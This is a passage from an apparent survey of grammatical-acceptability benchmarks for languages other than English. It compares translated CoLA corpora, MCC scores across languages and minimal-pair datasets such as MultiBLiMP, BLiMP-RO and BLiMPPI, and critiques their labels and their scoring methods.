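Translating CoLA seems to be a quick way to obtain a corpus in a language with few linguistics publications. In *Consolidating and Developing Benchmarking Datasets for the Nepali Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Nyachhyon, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o-mini to translate about 9,750 CoLA sentences into Nepali and corrected some of the translations by hand. About 70% of the Nepali sentences are labelled acceptable, as in the English original.

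The difficulty is that an English sentence is unacceptable because it breaks a rule of English, and the translation may break no rule of Nepali. Nyachhyon and colleagues give three examples:

| Unacceptable English sentence | Why the Nepali translation is acceptable |
|---|---|
| "What did Bill buy potatoes and?" | The question word stays after "and", as in "Bill bought potatoes and what?" |
| "Who do you think that will question Seamus first?" | Nothing in the sentence corresponds to the "that" which causes the problem in English. |
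| "many evidence was provided" | The Nepali word for "evidence" has a plural form, so it goes with "many". |

GPT-4o-mini also sometimes corrected errors it was supposed to preserve. Translation software is normally designed to produce fluent sentences, but here the unacceptable sentences have to stay unacceptable. Even a perfect translation would leave gaps, because CoLA cannot contain violations of rules that exist in Nepali but not in English.

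To avoid mismatched labels, Nyachhyon and colleagues recommend translating acceptable and unacceptable sentences in separate requests and adding the labels afterwards. Each Nepali sentence then has the label of its English original, but in all three examples that label is wrong for the translation. A Nepali speaker would have to judge the translations again. Native speakers did rate a random 1% of the translated data, which would be about 98 sentences from CoLA, for accuracy, fluency and cultural appropriateness. Fluency is a misleading criterion for this corpus because a fluent translation of an unacceptable sentence has probably lost the error.

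The scores also seem suspiciously high. The best model, a multilingual one with 276 million parameters, had an accuracy of 88.3% and a macro-F1 (a measure of accuracy averaged over the two classes) of 85.6%. With 70% of sentences acceptable, these figures imply an MCC of about 0.72, the same as the 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored on the English original. By the same calculation, a Nepali model with only 67 million parameters scored about 0.62, slightly above the larger BERT's 0.605 in English. The test sets differ, but it would be surprising if such small models judged Nepali this well. They may have learned to recognize awkward phrasing that GPT-4o-mini produced when it translated unacceptable sentences.

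### Training in one language and testing in another

Researchers can train a multilingual model on one language's corpus and test it on another's instead of translating the sentences. Trotta and colleagues did this with XLM-RoBERTa, a masked model trained on web text in many languages. The table gives average MCCs from three runs.

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on Italian | Tested on English |
|---|---|---|
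| Italian | 0.440 | 0.114 |
| English | 0.114 | 0.453 |
| Both | 0.517 | 0.508 |

Very little transferred from either language to the other. MCC may understate the transfer, because it depends on a cutoff the classifier learned in the first language. Measured by AUC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, Wang and colleagues' English probe did better than chance in Italian. Training on both languages helped, but it also roughly doubled the number of examples, so the improvement could come from more training on the task rather than from grammar the languages share.

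Adding more languages does not necessarily help. When Beauchemin and Khoury fine-tuned the same model on eight languages together, its MCC on Italian was only 0.117. About two-thirds of the training data were sentences by Norwegian learners, most of which are unacceptable, whereas most of ItaCoLA's are acceptable. They also trained for four epochs (passes through the data) instead of twelve, so the extra languages may not be the only reason for the low score.

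MELA, a multilingual collection, can be used for broader experiments of this kind. Barmina and colleagues describe it as combining existing corpora with new data for German, French, Spanish, Arabic, Icelandic and Japanese. The new sentences come mainly from linguistics books, so these languages at least have similar sources.

### Comparing MCCs across languages

Beauchemin and Khoury used the same settings to fine-tune a separate BERT-type model for each of eight languages. The table shows the labelled sentences they used and the test results.

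| Corpus | Language | Sentences | Share acceptable | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QFrCoLA | French | 25,153 | 69.5% | 0.578 |
| NoCoLA | Norwegian | 144,867 | 31.6% | 0.560 |
| CoLA | English | 9,594 | 70.3% | 0.544 |
| CoLAC | Chinese | 6,564 | 66.7% | 0.482 |
| DaLAJ | Swedish | 9,460 | 50.0% | 0.467 |
| ItaCoLA | Italian | 9,722 | 84.5% | 0.446 |
| RuCoLA | Russian | 10,656 | 72.7% | 0.379 |
| JCoLA | Japanese | 8,469 | 82.6% | 0.067 |

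The nearly equal Norwegian and English scores do not mean that the models have learned the two grammars equally well, because the tasks and the amounts of training data differed. The Norwegian model was trained on 116,195 labelled examples to detect learners' mistakes, while the English model was trained on 8,551 to judge linguists' examples.

Training details can matter as much as the language. Trotta and colleagues got 0.603 on ItaCoLA with an Italian BERT model, compared with 0.446 in the table. Someya and colleagues got 0.247 on JCoLA's journal sentences with a BERT model from the same Japanese research group, compared with 0.067 here. However, they discarded runs that failed on the development data. Differences of this size would change the ranking of the languages.

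The share of acceptable sentences also affects the MCC. Suppose a classifier is right about a share a of the acceptable sentences and a share b of the unacceptable ones. If π is the share of sentences that are acceptable and q is the share that the classifier accepts, then

q = πa + (1 − π)(1 − b)

MCC = (a + b − 1) × √[π(1 − π) ÷ (q(1 − q))]

A classifier that correctly labels 80% of acceptable sentences and 80% of unacceptable ones has an MCC of 0.60 if half the sentences are acceptable, as in DaLAJ. Its MCC is about 0.57 with CoLA's proportion of acceptable sentences and 0.48 with ItaCoLA's. So a classifier with the same MCC on DaLAJ and ItaCoLA is probably better at distinguishing acceptable from unacceptable sentences in Italian than in Swedish.

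When native speakers dispute a corpus's labels, models also can't be expected to score as high on it. An MCC of 0.46 is above the 0.384 that individual Japanese speakers scored on JCoLA's textbook sentences, but far below the 0.697 of the English speakers who judged CoLA. Dividing each model's score by the human score would not make results on the two corpora fully comparable, because the Japanese judges were crowd workers and the English speakers were PhD students in linguistics.

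## Building minimal-pair benchmarks in other languages

Accuracy on minimal pairs is easier to compare across languages than MCC, because it does not depend on the proportion of acceptable sentences or the amount of labelled training data. However, the pairs themselves still differ between languages. A builder has to find contrasts that exist in the language and produce enough examples of each. Some builders fill in templates, as was done for BLiMP. Others collect published examples, alter sentences from a corpus, or write pairs by hand and have a language model produce more.

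### Templates: three benchmarks for Chinese

*CLiMP* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) applies BLiMP's method to Mandarin Chinese. It contains 1,000 generated pairs for each of 16 paradigms, which cover nine phenomena, and the paper reports that people agreed with 95.8% of the labels. Chinese BERT averaged 81.8% accuracy, while LSTMs and 5-gram models scored only moderately above chance. The models did worst on binding, filler-gap dependencies and the *ba* construction, in which *ba* introduces an object before the verb.

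According to *SLING* (2022), a later Chinese benchmark, CLiMP's pairs are especially unreliable on the same three phenomena. *SLING* examined the first 50 *ba* pairs and found six with the labels reversed and at least nine in which both sentences were acceptable. A model that knew the construction perfectly would get the six wrong and about half of the nine right by chance, for a score of around 79%. Some of the models' apparent errors were therefore caused by faults in the test.

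A fault of this size can easily go unnoticed in an average. If the *ba* pairs were one of the 16 paradigms, a speaker who scored 79% on them and 100% on everything else would still average 98.7%. The high overall agreement that Xiang and colleagues report therefore doesn't rule out one or two bad templates.

*SLING* traces some of CLiMP's problems to its vocabulary, which was translated from BLiMP's English vocabulary. BLiMP's vocabulary marks features such as verb endings, which separate good sentences from bad ones in several English paradigms. These features don't help in building Chinese paradigms because Chinese words don't inflect. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) raises a different objection, that generated sentences may be odd in meaning and add noise. It uses test items written by hand to sound as natural as possible. *SLING*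 uses templates to edit sentences from a treebank, and people checked the results.

ZhoBLiMP went back to using templates. Its builders adapted some paradigms from BLiMP and took others from Chinese syntax journals and textbooks, according to *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025). ZhoBLiMP has 118 paradigms covering 15 phenomena, with about 300 pairs per paradigm. The models that Liu and colleagues trained on Chinese text needed roughly 500 million parameters and a billion tokens to reach about 80% accuracy.

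The human check on ZhoBLiMP was light. *BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that five people judged each of five pairs per paradigm. That makes about 2,950 judgments, compared with 6,700 for BLiMP, which has just over half as many paradigms. When SLING's builders examined 50 pairs from CLiMP's *ba* template, they found that 30% were faulty. At that rate, a random sample of five pairs would contain no faulty pair about a sixth of the time.

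### Published examples: JBLiMP

Someya and Oseki, two of the three people who built JCoLA, extracted minimal pairs from journal articles on Japanese syntax. They kept only the pairs for which most judges supported the published contrast. This left 331 pairs in 39 paradigms, according to the benchmark comparison in *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025).

Each pair in JBLiMP exists because a linguist thought it showed something about Japanese, so the benchmark did not have to start from a list of English phenomena. But it is small. A paradigm has eight or nine pairs on average, so a single pair changes its score by about 12 percentage points. Even the overall score is imprecise, with a margin of error of nearly five points in either direction for a model that gets 75% of the 331 pairs right. JBLiMP is useful for testing whether a model can handle the contrasts that syntacticians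 write about, but it is of little use for measuring how well the model knows any one of them.

### Altered corpus sentences: RuBLiMP and MultiBLiMP

RuBLiMP, a Russian benchmark with 45,000 pairs in 45 paradigms, starts from real sentences, so its acceptable sentences are as varied as ordinary writing. Its builders parsed these sentences in the style of Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks that share one annotation scheme across many languages, and wrote rules that introduce one error into each. Unlike a program that deletes random words, each rule targets a known part of the grammar. Linguistics students then judged whether pairs isolated the intended contrast.

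Jumelet and colleagues extended this approach to 101 languages by testing only agreement, between a subject and either a verb or a participle, in number, person or gender. No one on a project of this size can know all the languages, so the program has to work out for itself which ones have which rules. It builds the pairs in four steps:

1. **Extract.** Search the treebanks for nouns annotated as the subject of a verb. Skip joined subjects, as in "the cat and the dog", because their parts may have conflicting features.
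2. **Validate.** Count how often subject and verb match, separately for each feature value and for each order of subject and verb.
3. **Inflect.** Look up the verb in the treebanks or in UniMorph, a database of word forms, and replace it with a form that has a different value, so that "The boy walks" becomes "The boy walk".
4. **Balance.** Keep at most 100 pairs for each condition, favouring rare words and unusual distances between subject and verb. This reduced 1.4 million pairs to 128,321.

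The second step matters most, because a mismatch is an error only if the language forbids it. In a language with strict agreement,

P(verb has value x | subject has value x, word order) ≈ 1

In Dutch, when a plural subject precedes its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time. In Turkish, it is plural only 16.1% of the time. For example, "Oğlanlar yürüyorlar" and "Oğlanlar yürüyor" both mean "The boys are walking", but the second, which has a singular verb, follows the more common pattern. A minimal pair that counted the second sentence as an error would penalize models for assigning higher probability to ordinary Turkish. However, Turkish singular subjects take singular verbs 97.5% of the time, so the program can build pairs from those.

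The program accepts a rule if the match rate is significantly above 90% and rejects it if the rate is significantly below. If the rate is not significantly different from 90%, the program keeps the pairs and marks the agreement as uncertain. This often happens with small treebanks. Even a rule with no exceptions needs at least 22 examples to pass, and more after the correction for running many tests. In 14 of the 101 languages, no condition passed. A rule with a few exceptions can also pass, in which case some of the supposedly unacceptable sentences are acceptable. Jumelet and colleagues made spot checks in some languages but could not afford to have speakers check them all.

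The two best large models, with 70 billion and 27 billion parameters, both averaged 90.2%. Small models trained on a single language often did better. These Goldfish models, each trained on at most one gigabyte of text, exist for 70 of the languages and significantly outperformed every large model in 14 of them. Models were more likely to choose wrongly when their tokenizer split the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one.

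Newer models have not closed the gap between languages. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested six more recent or comparable model families on MultiBLiMP. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 98.9% in the seven languages with the most web text and 68.6% in the 36 with the least. Adding a sentence in the same language before each test sentence, such as the German for "This is a sentence in German", raised Gemma 4's overall average from 85.6% to 88.4%. The languages with little web text probably also tend to have small treebanks, so their low scores may reflect unreliable test pairs as well as gaps in the models' knowledge.

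### Hand-written pairs: BLiMP-NL and BLiMP-RO

The Dutch benchmark BLiMP-NL contains ten handwritten pairs for each of 84 paradigms, plus 90 more per paradigm that were generated with ChatGPT and checked by hand. It includes speakers' ratings of how acceptable the sentences are, as well as labels marking the better sentence in each pair.

Popa and colleagues followed a similar plan for Romanian. They chose 50 paradigms in ten areas of grammar and wrote about ten pairs for each paradigm. In five experiments, 260 native speakers made forced choices, and at least 50 people judged each item. The team dropped items with flaws such as a second error in the same sentence, which left 493 pairs. Because 15 of these appeared in two experiments, the results cover 508 items. People chose the intended sentence 96% of the time, and the majority chose it in all but one item.

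In twenty of the items, both sentences are acceptable, so they are not minimal pairs in the usual sense. For example, Romanian speakers normally omit a subject pronoun when the context makes the subject clear, but including it breaks no rule. People still chose the more natural sentence 97.1% of the time. An acceptability corpus with yes-or-no labels can't record such a preference.

To expand the set, Popa and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 a few examples and had it generate 120 pairs per paradigm. Two or three people judged each pair, and the team kept the 5,942 of 6,000 pairs that all their judges accepted. Any two judges of the same pair disagreed 2.6% of the time. That rate should have eliminated more than the 58 pairs the team dropped, so they may have corrected or replaced some.

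The table compares the size of the benchmarks built by each procedure.

| Benchmark | Source of the pairs | Pairs | Paradigms | Pairs per paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLiMP | templates | 16,000 | 16 | 1,000 |
| ZhoBLiMP | templates | 35,000 | 118 | about 300 |
| JBLiMP | journal articles | 331 | 39 | 8 or 9 |
| RuBLiMP | altered corpus sentences | 45,000 | 45 | 1,000 |
| BLiMP-NL | hand-written, then ChatGPT | 8,400 | 84 | 100 |
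| BLiMP-RO | hand-written, then Claude | 6,435 | 50 | about 130 |

The last procedure takes much less work with language models, since a small team can now use ten pairs to produce a hundred usable ones per paradigm. But the generated sentences may resemble the text that other models learned from, which may make them easier for those models. Results in Romanian are consistent with this problem but also with several others.

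### Contrasts that English lacks

Translating or adapting BLiMP for another language produces tests of the rules that language shares with English. But many languages have central rules with no English counterpart, and some lack rules that English has.

Turkish word order is an example of this freedom. "Bo the book read" is unacceptable in English, but Turkish speakers reorder sentences to change the emphasis, so most simple reorderings can't serve as the unacceptable sentence in a pair. TurBLiMP, a Turkish benchmark with 16 paradigms of 1,000 pairs each, still tests word order. Saetov and Gaynullin (2026), in *TatBLiMP*, adapted 15 of its paradigms to Tatar, a related language with similar freedom. They point out that the altered order must break a rule of grammar, not just go against a preference. In their word-order pairs, the unacceptable sentence scrambles the words inside an embedded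 clause.

Romanian marks some direct objects with the word *pe* and often adds a clitic, a short unstressed pronoun that refers to the same thing as the object. "I saw Ion" is "L-am văzut pe Ion", literally "him I-have seen *pe* Ion". Whether an object needs this marking depends on the type of noun, whether it refers to a living being (animacy) and how specific it is, among other things. Popa and colleagues found that people chose the intended sentence in 92.5% of judgments when the pairs varied the type of noun, but in only 81.4% when they varied animacy. The only item where most people disagreed with the label also tested animacy. RoBERT, a Romanian version of BERT, matched the labels on 92.3% of the animacy pairs, although its score includes the generated pairs, which people had already approved. The rule seems to be a matter of degree, but the labels treat it as yes or no, so RoBERT's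 higher score doesn't show that it is better at Romanian than Romanians are.

Romanian clitics also change position in negative commands. "Give me the book" is "Dă-mi cartea", with the clitic *mi* after the verb, but "Don't give me the book" is "Nu-mi da cartea", with *mi* before it. On clitics in negative commands, people scored 97.6% and RoBERT only 60.7%. A small GPT-2 model that Popa and colleagues trained on captions from children's videos got worse with more text, falling from 47.0% after a million words to 29.5% after ten million. It may have learned the order used in positive commands and applied it to negative ones too, though they did not test this.

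*Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment* (Gallagher and Heyer, 2026) shows with examples that the case of a Georgian subject depends on the tense of the verb.

| Tense | Subject | Object | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | nominative | dative | Mama sakhls ashenebs ("Father builds a house") |
| Past | ergative | nominative | Mamam sakhli aashena ("Father built a house") |
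| Perfect | dative | nominative | Mamas sakhli aushenebia ("Father has built a house") |

Georgian has an ergative case, which English lacks and which marks only the subject of certain past-tense verbs. Gallagher and Heyer used a query language to find suitable sentences in a Georgian treebank, and a native speaker helped create more ergative forms because the treebank had so few. Each of the resulting 370 items presents the same noun in three cases. A model passes an item only if it gives the correct form a higher probability than the other two, so guessing yields 33%.

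The next table groups their results by the correct case. The first three models are masked, and their scores come from the probability of the noun in its context. The last two are causal, and their scores come from the probability of the whole sentence.

| Model | Nominative | Dative | Ergative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 92–100% | 36–42% | 8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, large | 86–98% | 54–56% | 34% |
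| Georgian BERT | 96–100% | 70–74% | 40% |
| Georgian GPT-2 | 66–70% | 34–38% | 16% |
| mGPT, adapted to Georgian | 97–100% | 78–100% | 84% |

Gallagher and Heyer suggest that the ergative is hard because it is rare and has such a specific role. It occurs 475 times in the treebank, compared with 11,438 for the nominative and 10,034 for the dative. But most models did far worse on the dative than on the nominative, even though the two are almost equally common, so frequency can't be the whole explanation. Multilingual BERT's results look like those of a model that chooses the nominative by default. Such a model would score very well on items where the nominative is correct and very badly on the others, while knowing little about the rule. mGPT, a model of moderate size (1.3 billion parameters), did much better.

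Tatar nouns stay singular after a number. "Five books" is *bish kitap*, literally "five book", and the plural *bish kitaplar* is an error that copies the Russian and English pattern. Saetov and Gaynullin wrote 85 pairs for this contrast. They call it specific to Tatar because TurBLiMP has no similar contrast, although Turkish nouns behave the same way. A builder who starts from an existing list of phenomena can easily overlook a basic rule like this one.

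Saetov and Gaynullin regard this as the main weakness of their benchmark. Its 16 paradigms derive from BLiMP through TurBLiMP, and they leave out vowel harmony, the rule that makes the vowels of a suffix match those of the word. The plural of *kitap* is *kitaplar*, and a Tatar speaker would notice the error in *kitapler* at once. But Saetov and Gaynullin require every altered form to be a real word, as BLiMP's designers did when they left out "breaked". A form that violates harmony is never a real word, so the requirement excludes a central part of Tatar grammar, though it excludes very little of English.

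The remaining paradigms are easy for any model trained on enough Tatar. A 478-million-parameter model trained from scratch on Tatar literature scored 97.5%, compared with 92.4% for Gemma 4. According to the paper's abstract, every acceptable sentence comes from Tatar literary prose, but according to its description of the method, only about 26% are attested. The builders adapted or composed the rest, and a native speaker approved every pair.

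### Polarity items in 33 languages

MultiBLiMP's program works because any sentence with a subject and a verb could be used to test agreement. Polarity items such as "ever" are much rarer and vary more between languages, so BLiMPPI (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) combined shared software with settings for each language to produce 12,866 pairs in 33 languages.

The lists of polarity items came from linguistic descriptions where possible. For some languages, a program searched the treebanks instead. For every pronoun, determiner and adverb that occurs at least five times, it calculates how often the word appears with a negation or in another environment that permits polarity items. A cutoff of about 70% worked well in languages like Polish and Romanian, where "nobody" requires a negated verb ("nobody not came"). The cutoff is less reliable in languages like English, because many items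 have a second use. For example, "any" needs a negation or something similar in "I didn't see any", but not in "Any child knows that".

Next the program finds what permits the item in a real sentence and removes it. The method depends on the language:

- **Delete the negation.** Spanish "No vi ningún resultado" ("I saw no result") becomes "Vi ningún resultado".
- **Change the verb form.** Turkish "yapmadı" ("didn't do") becomes "yaptı" ("did").
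- **Replace a word.** Swedish "Few of them ever saw her again" becomes "Some of them ever saw her again".
- **Undo a question.** "Have you sent this to congress yet?" becomes "You have sent this to congress yet."

In Finnish and Lithuanian, negation changes too much of the sentence for this to work, so the program keeps the negation and replaces the polarity item with an ordinary word such as "someone".

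Güven and colleagues trained a 5-gram model for each language on comparable amounts of text. The models averaged 63.2%, ranging from 32.6% in one of the two written forms of Norwegian to 92.3% in Hungarian, which has only 13 pairs. Finnish and Lithuanian both scored about 89%, probably because "someone" so rarely appears near a negation that short word sequences are enough to pick out the acceptable sentence. Persian and Turkish scored well below 50%. Both languages attach the negation to the verb, so a model that counts whole words treats the negated verb as unrelated to the plain verb, and the negated form is presumably rarer.

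The 5-gram baseline also helps identify hard pairs. Twelve multilingual models averaged 94.5% on pairs it got right and 87.7% on pairs it got wrong. The difference was only 2.8 points for the best of them, Gemma 3 27B, so its knowledge of polarity items evidently goes well beyond common word sequences. However, its average of 97.9% gives six Indonesian pairs the same weight as 4,199 Russian ones.

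Deleting a negation creates a further problem because it shortens the unacceptable sentence, which tends to raise its total probability and should make the pair harder. In the seven languages with both kinds of pair, the multilingual models got 90.8% right when the program had deleted a word and 93.1% when it had replaced one, so length may have had a small effect. Güven and colleagues conclude that length does not distort the results, but their reasoning assumes that it would make the deletions easier.

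Speakers of 17 languages checked the labels by reviewing up to 30 pairs each. In 61 of their 638 judgments (9.6%), they said that the pair did not show the intended contrast. The rate was 7% or less in the languages that require a negated verb, 20% in German and 30% in English. In English, removing the negation from a sentence like "She doesn't talk to anyone" leaves "She talks to anyone", which is acceptable if it means that she will talk to any person at all. Another problem came from changing "without" to "with", which turned "without saying anything" into "with saying anything", a phrase that is ungrammatical for reasons unrelated to the polarity item.

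The 9.6% rejection rate does not estimate the share of all pairs that are faulty, because the sample was chosen partly by model preference. A third were pairs on which models most strongly preferred the sentence labelled unacceptable, where faults are likely to be common, and another third were pairs on which they most strongly preferred the acceptable one. Four people reviewed the German pairs, so 24 of the 61 rejections were in German, and without German the rate is 7.1%. Güven and colleagues corrected or removed the rejected pairs and regenerated the data where a rule was at fault. The audit still gives reason for caution about automatic methods, because English had the highest rate even though linguists have described it more thoroughly than any other language.

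### Breadth and depth in Romanian

MultiBLiMP has 2,056 Romanian pairs, all about agreement, and no native speakers have judged them for the benchmark. BLiMP-RO covers only Romanian but tests far more of its grammar. Popa and colleagues scored the same models on both benchmarks, using SLOR.

| Model | Hand-written items | Generated pairs | MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM, 9 billion parameters | 82% | 91% | 96% |
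| Salamandra, 7 billion parameters | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| RoGPT2, Romanian only | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| RoBERT, Romanian only | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-BERT, 10 million words of captions | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| Trigram model, same captions | 61% | 58% | 58% |

EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, gets almost one in five of the hand-written Romanian items wrong, while people get one in 25 wrong. The margin of error on the hand-written score is less than three points in either direction, so chance can't explain the difference. The last column alone would wrongly suggest that the model has nearly mastered Romanian grammar.

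One possible cause is the choice of phenomena. RoGPT2 scored 95.5% and RoBERT 97.6% on BLiMP-RO's agreement pairs alone, almost the same as on MultiBLiMP, and their lower overall scores came from other areas such as binding. Popa and colleagues do not break down EuroLLM's scores this way, but the choice of phenomena cannot explain the nine-point gap between its scores on the hand-written and generated pairs, because both sets cover the same 50 paradigms.

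The generated sentences may be more predictable, because Claude probably writes more typical Romanian than a linguist trying to isolate a contrast. Large models may judge typical sentences more accurately. The hand-written sentences are also short, with a median of six words, which gives a model little context. Popa and colleagues don't report the length of the generated ones. MultiBLiMP's acceptable sentences come from public treebanks, so large models may have been trained on some of them.

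Human filtering of the generated pairs is a less likely explanation. Removing 58 of 6,000 pairs can raise a score by only about one point, unless the team had already corrected or replaced many others.

The scoring method could also contribute. On the hand-written items, RoGPT2 scored 93.9% by total log-probability, 90.4% by SLOR and 87.2% by average log-probability per token. EuroLLM's multilingual tokenizer might make its score more sensitive to the method than RoGPT2's, but Popa and colleagues report only SLOR for EuroLLM, so the size of this effect is unknown.

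Any explanation also has to account for the small models, which show the opposite pattern. GPT-BERT did best on the hand-written items and worst on MultiBLiMP. Short sentences with common words may suit a model trained only on children's videos, while sentences from treebanks contain many words that were not in its training data. If so, which benchmark seems easiest depends on the model's training data, and the hand-written items are not harder in general.

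Other comparisons don't follow the Romanian pattern closely either. In Güven and colleagues' results, EuroLLM got 94.7% of Romanian polarity pairs right and 97.7% of MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs, a difference of only three points when both sets used treebank sentences. Beauchemin and colleagues tested 77 open models on 1,761 hand-made pairs in Quebec French and on the French part of MultiBLiMP, and the models consistently scored higher on the hand-made pairs. In Romanian, at least, Popa and colleagues' 19 models ranked almost identically on the hand-written and generated pairs, so the choice between those two sets affects a model's score much more than its rank.

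### Languages with both kinds of test

Russian, Japanese and Quebec French each have an acceptability corpus and a minimal-pair benchmark. If both kinds of test measure the same knowledge, models should rank in roughly the same order on each and do worst on the same phenomena. The results so far are too patchy to show whether they do.

In Russian, how competent a model appears depends heavily on the format. On Wang and colleagues' pooled sentences, the log-probabilities of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored slightly below chance. A Llama model of the same size got 98.4% of BLiMPPI's Russian pairs right. But the two tests used different sentences and errors, and we can't tell from one model whether the two formats would rank several models alike. The difficulty of a phenomenon also varies between benchmarks with the same format. Güven and colleagues report that polarity items were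 among the hardest phenomena in RuBLiMP, yet the multilingual models averaged 98.7% on them in BLiMPPI.

JCoLA and JBLiMP, the Japanese tests, both contain examples from linguistics journals, which should make them easier to compare. But both have so few examples of some phenomena that those phenomena could rank differently on the two tests by chance.

Quebec French allows the fairest comparison of the two formats, because QFrCoLA and QFrBLiMP both draw on the same 25,153 sentences from the Quebec government's language guide. The results so far differ. On QFrCoLA, a fine-tuned CamemBERT did better on semantics than on morphology or anglicisms. On QFrBLiMP, Beauchemin and colleagues found that models consistently failed on phenomena that require a deep understanding of meaning. But the models, scoring and categories also differ, so this is not yet evidence that the two formats lead to different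 conclusions.

Some of QFrBLiMP's pairs are also hard for people. Twelve Quebec speakers judged every pair, and on average 86.3% of them agreed with the majority. For sentences that end in a stranded preposition, the average was 69.8%, compared with about 61% if all twelve had guessed. A low model score on those pairs may reflect disputed labels.

Wang and colleagues' results for Dutch and Chinese come closest to a direct comparison, but they cover too few models, with scores too close, to show whether the two formats rank models similarly. Researchers could score many models on the same Quebec French sentences in both formats, if they kept the paired sentences out of any classifier's training data.
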